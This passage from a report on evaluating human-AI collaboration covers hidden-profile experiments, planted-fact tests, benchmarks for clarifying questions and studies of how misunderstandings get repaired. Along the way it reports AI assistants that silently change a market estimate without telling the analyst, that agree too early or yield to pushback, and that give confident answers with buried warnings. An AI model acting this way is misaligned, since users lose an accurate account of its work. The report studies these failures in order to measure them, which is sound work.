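where v is the improvement in the best possible decision that the information allows. By this measure, an assistant that knows less overall can be worth more to the analyst than a better-informed one, if what it knows is new.

### Hidden profiles with language models

Groups of AI agents also fail at hidden profiles. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 tasks. After discussion, agents with different parts of the evidence chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, while a single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time. They also tested people on three of the tasks. People's accuracy was 38.5 percent after discussion and 60.4 percent with all the evidence, compared with 23.3 and 73.3 percent for GPT-4.1 on the same tasks.

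Li and colleagues then made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. The agents could reason with the facts, but normally didn't bring them up. Telling them to share everything worked less well, with 46.7 percent accuracy on the three tasks. Weaker groups settled too early, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". An assistant might similarly follow its user's stated view, but these agents were agreeing with each other, and a user's opinion could have a stronger or weaker effect.

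*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, used more realistic material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and source code. Dividing the decisive facts among agents lowered the success rate of eight models by an average of 22.9 percentage points, compared with giving all the facts to one model. Success fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. The analyst faces the same risk, because the assistant may have the right page among several hundred and never mention it.

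Sharing everything can also hurt performance. In one set of tax problems, some agents had source documents but none of the decisive facts. When Park and colleagues removed those agents' messages and had a model decide again, success rose from 21 to 69 percent. An evaluator who credits an assistant for every fact it produces would reward messages like these.

Two experiments added an AI facilitator to groups of people. In one, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event using 30 facts. Groups with a GPT-4o facilitator brought up 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one. But 23 percent of the groups with a facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

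Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group should have chosen based on the facts it had mentioned, adding a point for each advantage and subtracting one for each drawback. The best city scored highest in 63 percent of the groups with the AI facilitator. By this scoring, at least 40 percent of those groups had enough evidence in the chat to identify the best city but chose another, and they would have counted as successes under a measure based only on the facts mentioned.

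Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three choosing a faculty candidate. Their facilitator knew no facts about the candidates, but it summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early agreement. It raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate from 32.6 to 56.5 percent, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

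More disclosure explains only part of this gain. Of the six private facts about the best candidate, groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 on average, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, not clearly more than groups without one, yet they decided as well as groups with a shared facilitator. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were more likely to agree, so some of the improvement may come from better agreement rather than better use of information. The task may also have been easier than the choice of a city, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate instead of the same wrong one.

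In both experiments, the AI held none of the evidence. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) is closer to the analyst's situation. A human leader solved hidden profiles with three followers, either all people or all AI agents, and half of the clues were private. But leading three followers is a different job from working with one assistant. It is plausible that an ordinary human-assistant pair decides better when they exchange unique facts, but the support for this is indirect.

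### Planting facts and counting what happens to them

The heat pump company can test that hypothesis with an exercise. It asks an analyst and an assistant to write a launch plan for Poland and invents 12 facts for them. Four facts appear in both the analyst's briefing and the assistant's files. Four more are only in the briefing, and the last four are only in the files. Each fact should have one specific effect on the plan. The evaluator then checks three things for each fact:

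- Mentioned: a party that has the fact states it in the chat or in the main text of a draft.
- Acknowledged: the other party responds to the content, for example by asking about it or drawing a conclusion from it. "Noted, thanks" doesn't count.
- Changed the decision: the final plan contains the effect that the fact should have.

The table shows invented results for one pair.

| Who has it | Fact | Effect it should have | Mentioned | Acknowledged | Changed the plan |
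|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The budget is €2 million | Spending stays below that | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both | The main product is a 12 kW heat pump | The plan puts it first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both | The customers are owners of single houses | Advertising leaves out apartment blocks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | The heating season starts in October | The launch comes earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
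| Analyst | A distributor is about to drop a rival brand | The company approaches it first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst | The factory can supply only 3,000 units | The sales forecast stops at 3,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Analyst | Management has ruled out its own service centers | Local partners do the repairs | Yes | No | No |
| Analyst | The Warsaw office can't start before June | The launch is in June or later | No | No | No |
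| Assistant | Subsidies require a registration that takes four months | The company registers before the launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant | A rival has cut its prices by 15 percent | The plan lowers the price or defends it | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant | The trade statistics include air conditioners | The market estimate shrinks | No | No | Yes |
| Assistant | The transport contract ends in August | The plan includes the cost of a new one | No | No | No |

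All four shared facts influenced the plan, but only three of the eight unique ones did. The shared facts serve as a control, because if the pair had also failed to use those, the problem would have been in planning, not in the exchange of information.

The company should report the two sides separately, because their failures need different remedies. The analyst mentioned three of four facts, the assistant acknowledged two, and one changed the plan. The assistant replied sensibly to the factory's limit but left the forecast at 5,000 units. The analyst never mentioned the Warsaw office, though a question from the assistant might have brought it up.

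The assistant mentioned two of its four facts, the analyst acknowledged one, and two changed the plan. One of the two that changed the plan was about the air conditioners, which the assistant removed from the market estimate without telling the analyst. The estimate is now better, but the analyst can't explain it to management. In a human discussion, a fact usually has to come up before it can affect the group's decision, but an assistant that writes the plan can use a fact without mentioning it. The company should therefore record all three counts and not infer one from another. The evaluator can check the assistant's log to find out why the transport contract is missing. The assistant may never have opened the file, or it may have read the fact and left it out.

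Before using the exercise, the company should check that it can be done well with all the facts but not with one side's facts alone. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with one agent's share. The company can run the same two tests, but it would need its own thresholds because its plan has many separate items. It should also remove each fact in turn, as Park and colleagues did, to see whether the remaining ones still support the answer. If the assistant recommends early registration for subsidies even when the relevant fact is missing from its files, the recommendation is not evidence that it used that fact.

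Someone also has to decide which messages mention which facts. Alsobay and colleagues had GPT-4o mark them, while Córdova and colleagues coded the messages by hand. *Hidden profile discussion coding* (Thürmer, Wieber and colleagues, 2018) provides a coding scheme for human groups. For the last count, the person who checks the plan needs only the plan and the list of effects, and should not see the conversation.

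The same exercise can test whether the assistant gives in to the user's opinion. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, the analyst begins by naming a preferred price. If the rival's price cut reaches the plan less often in those sessions, the stated preference is probably suppressing it. To make the exercise a true hidden profile, the company could also add an overall choice, such as whether to open a branch or sell through a distributor, and arrange the facts so that each side's eight facts favor the wrong answer.

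Planted facts are easier to share than real ones, because an analyst can assume that any line in a written briefing may matter but has no such cue for a half-remembered phone call. Alsobay and colleagues disabled copying so that participants couldn't paste in their whole briefing. If the company's analysts normally paste documents into the chat, it should allow this in the exercise too, and expect the count of mentioned facts to be high and uninformative. One conversation with eight unique facts gives only a rough score, because a single fact changes it by 12.5 percentage points. The company needs many pairs and several sets of facts before it compares assistants.

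## Measuring questions

In the launch-plan exercise, a question from the assistant might have brought up the Warsaw office's start date, so questions are an obvious thing to measure. A program can roughly count them by looking for question marks, but the count wouldn't distinguish between "When can Warsaw start?", "Are you sure about that forecast?" and "How was your trip?", which people ask for different reasons.

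### Four kinds of question

| Kind | The analyst asks the assistant | The assistant asks the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | "Which rivals cut their prices this year?" | "When can the Warsaw office start?" |
| Check of understanding | "So the subsidy goes to the buyer?" | "By 'the market', do you mean heat pumps only?" |
| Challenge to a plan | "Why would 5,000 households buy this in the first year?" | "The factory can supply only 3,000 units. Do you still want a forecast of 5,000?" |
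| Social follow-up | "You mentioned Denmark. What's interesting about it?" | "You said the call with the distributor was difficult. What happened?" |

A clarifying question settles what the other party wants before work starts. It can be a request for information or a check of understanding. Studies often count both kinds together. Bales's scheme put requests for information and confirmation in one category, and Losada's unreliable ratio of inquiry to advocacy didn't separate them either.

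The best-known research on questions is about social follow-ups. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) found that strangers getting acquainted liked partners who asked more questions, especially follow-up questions. In speed-dating data, they found that people who asked more follow-up questions were more likely to get a second date. In one experiment, described in the poster *It doesn't hurt to ask* (2016), 199 pairs chatted for fifteen minutes. The researchers told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. People told to ask more seemed more responsive to their partners.

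An independent audit later found minor reporting errors but confirmed the conclusions (*Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*). The speed-dating result is more disputed. Kluger and Malloy's reanalysis, *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reached different conclusions, and the original researchers replied that it contained three core mistakes. Part of the dispute is whether asking questions is a trait of the person or depends on both partners. The same doubt applies to an assistant, which may ask one analyst more questions than another because that analyst writes vaguer briefs.

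Even if every result is correct, the results only concern liking, and none of these conversations had a task that the pair could do well or badly. An assistant that ends every reply with a friendly question would score high on a simple question count, but it might please the analyst without improving the report.

Flight crews routinely check their understanding. A pilot who receives a new altitude from air traffic control repeats it so the controller can correct a mistake before the aircraft climbs. The check helps only if someone compares the two versions, so an evaluator should record whether a check exposed a difference. Some checks follow a confusing answer and begin a repair, which needs to be measured separately.

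Airlines also train junior pilots to challenge a captain's plan, because rank can keep them silent. That reason doesn't apply to an AI assistant, which has no career to protect. The effect of challenges is also hard to isolate. For example, arguing against early agreement was only one of several things Córdova and colleagues' facilitator did.

### Leading people and leading AI agents

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) more directly compares requests for information made to human and AI partners. In the study, 249 people each led six groups of human followers and six groups of AI followers built on GPT-4o, and about half led the human groups first. The followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect their clues and then divide 100 percentage points among five possible answers. Because the researchers randomly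 assigned each leader to several human groups, they could estimate how much the leader contributed to the results. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 10 percent for those one standard deviation below.

People who led human groups well usually led AI groups well too. Scores for leading the two kinds of group correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88). Some of this correlation reflects abilities other than leadership, since typing fast and being good at puzzles help in both tests. Controlling for puzzle skill, intelligence and typing speed lowered the correlation to 0.52, or 0.69 after the same correction.

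They also tested how five features of the conversations related to the leaders' contributions, after accounting for puzzle skill. Each figure in the table is the difference in contribution, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the feature.

| Feature | Human followers | AI followers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Number of turns | 0.20 | 0.18 |
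| Plural pronouns such as "we" | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Number of words | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

Questions accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in leaders' contributions in both tests, and turns for 3 to 4 percent. When the researchers entered all five features together, the figure for questions fell to 0.10 in both tests and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level, while those for turns hardly changed. The turn count is a total, so this result isn't evidence for balanced participation. More turns may simply have given a leader more chances to hear a missing clue.

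This is the most direct test of transfer, because the same people did the same kind of task with human and AI partners, and the researchers scored both in the same way. It supports the modest claim that people who ask AI agents more questions tend to get better results when the agents hold private facts. But the analysis of conversations was exploratory, and nobody told leaders to ask more questions, so good leaders may ask more because they have already worked out which clue is missing.

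The setting also differs from the analyst's. The puzzles needed no outside knowledge, every follower was guaranteed to hold useful private clues, and the leader asked the questions, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant should question the analyst. Some leaders found strong human followers better to work with because they filtered information and occasionally suggested a strategy. Weidmann and colleagues haven't yet linked the scores to leadership at work. The two tests were highly correlated, but positive emotion was a weaker predictor with AI followers, so some habits of a good leader may not transfer.

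### Whether assistants ask when a request is incomplete

Older assistants rarely asked clarifying questions. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15 percent of ambiguous questions about a text. By early 2026, models differed widely in how often they asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three models office tasks with some information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. We can't tell from these rates which model asked the right amount, because an agent could complete some of the tasks without the missing information.

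Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) modified 300 programming and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* so that agents would need to ask questions. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". An agent usually discovers a gap only after starting work. It can then ask a simulated human, which supplies the missing detail only if the question targets a gap. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking.

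In April, Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks. It solved 91 percent with full information (counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded), but only 39 percent when it had to decide what to ask. It asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the information, and 54 percent of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23 percent of the gaps.

Newer models do much better. In the current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be the percentage of tasks solved, since GPT-5.4's 9.7 is close to its average success rate in April. Opus 4.6 averaged 24 percent then, so changes in the test may explain part of the rise in scores. A high success rate means that a model found most of the gaps, because it could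 rarely solve a task otherwise, but it doesn't show how many unnecessary questions the model asked.

An assistant that does well on one test may still fail to ask questions in another setting. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and working information. It made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks vague or missing, and recorded 20,160 runs. With three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of the runs with incomplete instructions on average. With the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6 percent. Evaluators therefore have to test the model in the harness that analysts will use.

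The kind of gap also matters. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5 percent of runs, and *AM-Bench* estimates that answers to their questions would have raised this to 36.6 percent. When a constraint was missing, such as a ban on using certain files, agents finished the work as often as with full instructions but broke the unstated rule every time. Answers to their questions would have raised success only from 0 to 3.2 percent. Nobody replied to the agents, so both gains are estimates, and they assume that a reply would have supplied everything missing. In the heat pump case, a missing ban on contacting a distributor is more worrying than a missing title for the report, because the assistant may not notice that anything is wrong.

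Vague wording can also hide a gap in a brief. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *LHAW* that references such as "the file" often led agents to confident but wrong assumptions, whereas removing the detail entirely may make the gap easier to notice. The AM-Bench estimates fit this, since asking would have helped far more when the goal was missing than when it was vague. The company should test its assistant with both vague briefs and briefs that omit details.

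### What training for collaboration changed

Ordinary training often rewards a model for its next reply, and a direct answer usually looks more helpful than a question. To train CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues had another model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. They rewarded replies that led to a good result, kept the conversation short and received high engagement ratings from a judge model.

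After training on computer code, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of ambiguous questions about a text, up from 16.3 percent. But it also asked unnecessarily more often, answering only 72.3 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4 percent. At these rates, the trained model chooses correctly between asking and answering more often than the untrained one only if more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

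A study also had 201 people write documents with either the original model, the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions, or the trained model. Those using the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied than those using the original, and spent 10.4 percent less time. They spent 15.6 percent less time than those using the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. Participants rated their own documents, so the study has no independent measure of quality. The training also rewarded shorter conversations, so the time saved may not come from better questions. One participant complained that the trained model asked for information it already had.

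Later methods reward the questions more directly. Trinh and colleagues gave a model a reward for each question that targeted a gap and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompts alone made models ask about everything or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng therefore trained models with separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. The second reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

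Agents can also ask fewer repeated questions without training. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. The check removed 20 percent of the questions a judging model rated least valuable but only 5 percent of those it rated most valuable. In online shopping, however, the check sometimes treated options listed on a product page as the customer's preferences, and so blocked questions the agent should have asked.

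### When a question is worth asking

A question interrupts someone, so it should save more than it costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have agents weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the effort it takes the user. For rework, the comparison is simple. Let p₀ be the chance of a wrong guess without asking, p₁ the chance after asking, R the time needed to redo the work, and c the cost of the interruption. The expected cost is p₀R without the question and p₁R + c with it, so the assistant should ask when

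(p₀ − p₁) × R > c

Suppose a wrong definition of "the market" would take 20 minutes to correct, and answering a question takes the analyst 1 minute. If asking lowers the chance of a wrong definition from 25 to 5 percent, it saves 0.20 × 20 = 4 minutes on average, which is worth the interruption. If the brief already makes the definition fairly clear, asking might lower the chance only from 3 to 1 percent, which saves 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes and isn't worth the analyst's minute. In this example, a question is worth asking only if it lowers the chance of a wrong definition by more than 5 percentage points.

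Asking helps only if the answer makes an error less likely, however unsure the assistant is. If the assistant is very unsure how many heat pumps Poland will install in 2030 but the analyst doesn't know either, the question saves nothing. An error can also do much more harm than the rework it causes. Suppose nobody would notice the wrong definition, and the resulting decision would harm the company as much as losing 600 minutes of work. Reducing the chance of that error by even 2 percentage points would then save 12 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask.

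Estimating these numbers during the work is difficult. Dong and colleagues' method did as well as or better than manually tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted it for customer service and shopping, it didn't reduce the burden on users. In a follow-up with three GPT models and a fixed limit on questions, the agents chose less valuable questions with the method than without it. The rule can be right even when an assistant estimates the probabilities poorly.

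A fixed limit on questions requires no estimates, but it also blocks useful questions. In the same study, agents with no limit asked an average of 2.8 questions per session. A limit of two cut the estimated burden on users by 52 percent but kept only 71 percent of the improvement that came from asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives another reason to ask fewer questions in programming tasks: extra questions bring irrelevant information into the conversation, which offsets what the agent learns.

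### Scoring questions instead of counting them

Raw question counts mislead because they weigh useful questions and time-wasting ones equally. In Zhang and colleagues' telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A count alone would make GPT-4.1 look more collaborative, even though it gained about 1 point per question, compared with about 20 for GPT-6 Astra.

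The number of questions is also a poor measure of how tiring they are. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 74 percent of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with less valuable questions more tiring. Question length hardly predicted their choice.

An evaluator needs a rule for deciding which questions are necessary. Zhang and colleagues use four conditions, which fit the market report well: the answer isn't already in the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. "When can Warsaw start?" meets all four if no file contains the date, but "What is our budget?" is unnecessary if the figure is in the brief.

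Trinh and colleagues turn this into a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the assistant's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the heat pump company deliberately leaves ten gaps in a set of briefs and tests four assistants. In these invented results, each relevant question resolves a different gap. The last two columns show the minutes saved if each resolved gap saves 4 or 20 minutes, after subtracting 1 minute for every question.

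| Assistant | Questions | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Net minutes (4 per gap) | Net minutes (20 per gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.22 | 0 | 32 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 88% | 70% | 0.78 | 20 | 132 |
| D | 40 | 9 | 23% | 90% | 0.36 | −4 | 140 |

B and C ask equally many questions, but C resolves far more gaps. D resolves the most, but it wastes so much of the analyst's time that A, which never asks, is better when resolving a gap is worth 4 minutes. Above 16 minutes, D is the best of the four, although its Ask-F1 is less than half of C's. Ask-F1 gives needless questions and missed gaps similar weight, so the company should report precision and recall separately and add the minutes saved if it can estimate them.

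Ask-F1 also doesn't test whether an assistant can start work on a complete brief without asking questions, because every HiL-Bench task contains gaps. The company should include complete briefs and record how often the assistant does this. It can write the briefs in pairs, with one version that states the market definition and one that omits it. An assistant that asks about the definition in both versions is asking out of habit, not because it noticed the gap.

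Some missing details don't matter. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each incomplete task and classified the gap as harmless if the agents succeeded every time. The company can test its own briefs this way, and should repeat the test when it changes the assistant, since a stronger model may correctly infer what a weaker one had to ask about.

Evaluators also need to look for questions that the assistant should have asked but didn't. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, customers had about seven unstated requirements on average, and agents learned only 31 percent of them even without a limit on questions. An assistant that asks one excellent question and misses six others would get a perfect average for question value. Recall accounts for the missed questions, but it requires a list of gaps made in advance, which ordinary transcripts don't have. For those transcripts, the company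 can ask the analyst afterwards which corrections a question would have prevented.

How readily the person volunteers information can also change the result. With GPT-6 Astra limited to one question, Zhang and colleagues' check against earlier answers raised the task score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the original instructions, which made them more forthcoming. Real analysts probably vary too, so the company should include people who write long briefs and people who send one line.

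A good question doesn't help if the assistant ignores the answer. Scale Labs reports that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved about 20 percent of the HiL-Bench tasks, although Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43 percent and GLM's was 30 percent. Gemini resolved more gaps but was less efficient at turning the answers into finished work. For each necessary question, the evaluator should check whether the report uses the answer, as with the planted facts. If the analyst replies that Warsaw can't start before June and the plan still says April, the assistant gets credit for asking but not for using the answer.

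## Measuring the repair of misunderstandings

A good question can prevent a misunderstanding, but some happen anyway. Suppose the analyst writes "use the spring figures", meaning the forecast that management approved in March, and the assistant bases a chapter on last spring's actual sales. Someone has to notice the mix-up, point it out and get it corrected. Conversation analysts call this process "repair".

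### Trouble, signal and fix

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) summarizes the classic account of repair, which Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks published in 1977. A repair has three parts. The trouble source is the remark that causes the problem, here "the spring figures". The initiation signals that something is wrong, and the completion fixes it. The trouble source can be a correct remark that someone misheard or didn't follow.

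Either party can signal the problem and either can fix it, so there are four types of repair. In these examples, the analyst's words are the trouble source.

| Who signals | Who fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Analyst | "Use the spring figures. Sorry, I mean the March forecast." |
| Analyst | Assistant | The analyst can't remember what the forecast is called, and the assistant supplies the name. |
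| Assistant | Analyst | The assistant asks "Which spring figures?" and the analyst explains. |
| Assistant | Assistant | The analyst writes that the transport contract ends in July, and the assistant replies that it ends in August. |

People generally prefer to let speakers correct themselves. Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant to write a chapter using "the spring figures", which could mean more than one set. The assistant can start the repair before doing any work by asking "Which spring figures?" If it misreads the request and writes the chapter instead, the analyst has to notice the misreading in the result and correct it in the next message. Conversation analysts call this later correction third-position repair because it follows the request and the mistaken reply.

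Misunderstandings are common in everyday talk. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages, including Dutch, Lao and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases where a listener signaled trouble, or one every 1.4 minutes. They didn't count corrections that speakers started themselves, so repair as a whole was even more frequent.

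Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three kinds of signal. They could leave the problem unspecified ("Huh?"), ask about one part ("Who?") or offer their own understanding for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific signal they could, which takes them a few more words but saves the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the signal and the fix together were no longer than the remark they repaired.

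"Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems" reports that people in informal conversation signal trouble hearing or understanding each other about once every 1.4 minutes. They do this in three ways: asking an open question ("Huh?"), asking about a specific part ("Who?"), or offering an interpretation to confirm ("You mean Anna?"). The rate isn't a target for human-assistant pairs, because typed messages remove mishearing and an assistant may work alone for hours. But the three signals are useful for judging an assistant's questions. An analyst can answer "Do you mean the March forecast?" with just a yes, while "Please clarify your request" leaves the analyst to find the problem.

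### Grounding and reading back

Repair is part of what Clark and Brennan (1991) called grounding, the process in which partners establish that they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. *Team Communication as a Collaborative Process* (Gervits, Eberhard and Scheutz, 2016) describes two phases of grounding. One partner presents something, and then the other gives evidence of having understood it, for example by saying "okay", answering the question or taking the right next step. If the evidence is missing or looks wrong, the partners start a repair.

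How much evidence partners need depends on how serious a mistake would be. They also try to keep their joint effort low. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) called this the principle of least collaborative effort. In their experiment, people described abstract shapes to a partner who couldn't see which one they meant. A speaker might begin with a long description of someone ice skating with both arms out in front, and later say only "the ice skater". The long description was worth the effort because it saved both partners work in later rounds.

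Medical and flight crews make an extra effort to check that they have understood each other because a mistake can kill someone. A nurse may repeat a doctor's order for a dose, just as a pilot repeats a new altitude to air traffic control, since "okay" would show only that the listener heard something. In closed-loop communication, the first speaker then confirms or corrects this read-back.

A 2004 experiment by Clark and Krych, which Gervits and colleagues describe, shows how much feedback can matter. Pairs built Lego models from one partner's instructions, and they made eight times as many errors when the builder had only a recording. But using a recording removed every kind of feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much a formal read-back adds to a conversation in which people can already ask questions.

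Gervits and colleagues studied ten pairs searching a set of offices for colored boxes. One partner directed the search by headset from an incomplete map. In the five better pairs, the directors more often checked their understanding by paraphrasing what they had just heard, and the partners corrected their own words more often. This is weak evidence that checking helps, because four of the five better pairs already knew each other, compared with one of the other five. The reported statistics also appear to count two periods from the same person as independent observations.

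### When an assistant continues despite a problem

A person who is unsure usually hesitates or asks, but an assistant may produce a finished answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models 2,600 math problems that had no answer because information was missing or contradictory. The models responded appropriately to between 18 and 45 percent of them. In 42 to 70 percent of the wrong responses, the model mentioned the problem but gave an answer anyway, so an analyst who reads only the final answer would miss the warning. Those figures are approximate because they come from a simple classifier with 75 percent accuracy.

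The researchers then questioned every answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" GPT-4o kept more than 99 percent of its correct answers to solvable problems, but it also kept about 72 percent of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62 to 70 percent of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but abandoned 31 to 43 percent of its correct ones. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts successful corrections or abandoned correct answers. Both models are old, but a test of any assistant needs to question both correct and wrong answers.

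Logs of real use suggest that people do most of the repair. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) examined conversations from WildChat, Bing Chat and other sources. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found language models initiated grounding far less often than people did, and that early failures to ground predicted poor performance later. The link between early failures and later performance is a correlation, and hard requests might cause both.

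*The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements, based on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who worked on systems with language models at large technology organizations. In one-shot assistance, the user corrects the output afterwards. In weak collaboration, the user and system have many exchanges, but the user still has to work out what went wrong and steer the system back, which the paper calls asymmetric repair. In grounded collaboration, the system also states its assumptions and helps to expose misunderstandings.

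Some of the practitioners' teams tried to reach the third arrangement by narrowing tasks, asking the system to restate its assumptions, and providing ways to undo changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose judging a collaboration by who carries the burden of repair. The interviews show that practitioners recognize the problem, but they don't show how common it is or whether sharing the burden improves results. The short paper also doesn't name the models.

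### An experiment with twelve baskets

Zeng and colleagues compared people and AI in a task based on the 1986 experiment. A director saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them by text chat to a matcher, who had to put the same baskets in that order and also had a few extra ones. Both could write as often as they liked. They repeated the task for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The AI was GPT-5.2, a model that can process images, with its reasoning mode turned off.

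| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | about 80% | +4.0 points |
| Human | AI | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| AI | Human | 17 | about 85% | −15.3 points |
| AI | AI | 18 | about 92% | −5.3 points |

Human pairs ended above 90 percent and used fewer words with each round. They settled on short names such as "scary rodent", and one director could say "the one we worked hard on last time". The AI directors began well but kept adding details to descriptions that the matcher had already understood.

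In one conversation, a human matcher asked about the band below the rim to tell two similar baskets apart. After several questions over the first two rounds, the matcher had placed the right basket both times. In the third round, the AI described a completely different basket, and in the fourth, it described one that the matcher had already placed. The matcher clearly objected. The AI acknowledged the objection with "Got it" but insisted that its choice was correct, which led to another error.

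Repairs also failed when the AI was the matcher. It sometimes asked for confirmation, received a correct answer and still chose the wrong basket. Some human matchers stopped asking questions, apparently because they had decided the AI couldn't help. Zeng and colleagues illustrate these failures with examples but haven't yet counted the repairs.

Read-backs may not transfer to AI assistants. When a nurse repeats a dose, a mishearing usually changes the words, but an assistant can copy a sentence perfectly and still misread it. In the conversations, AI matchers paired with AI directors often repeated the whole description before placing a basket, sometimes the wrong one. A better check would be to have the assistant state a consequence of the instruction. If the assistant writes "I'll use the March forecast of 5,000 units, so last year's sales of 3,800 won't appear in this chapter", the analyst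 can see which figures it has chosen.

GPT-5.2 has successors, and the reasoning setting may matter as much as the model. In a follow-up with only AI pairs, fourth-round accuracy was 92 percent with low or medium reasoning and 100 percent with high reasoning, compared with 77 percent in the main experiment. Each setting had at most two runs. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground there either, because accuracy didn't rise steadily and the conversations stayed wordy. But part of the AI directors' decline may have come from losing track of the baskets' order, which more reasoning could prevent.

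### Performance lost over many turns

A misunderstanding can start when an assistant guesses at a missing detail and later treats the guess as settled. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. Average scores fell from 90 to 65 out of 100. The models often answered too early, made wrong assumptions about missing details and then relied on their earlier attempts.

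The simulated user's job was only to supply the next detail, so a real analyst who points out mistakes might recover some of the loss. Laban and colleagues still expect the loss to be larger in real conversations, because their simulated users were unusually orderly and eventually supplied every detail.

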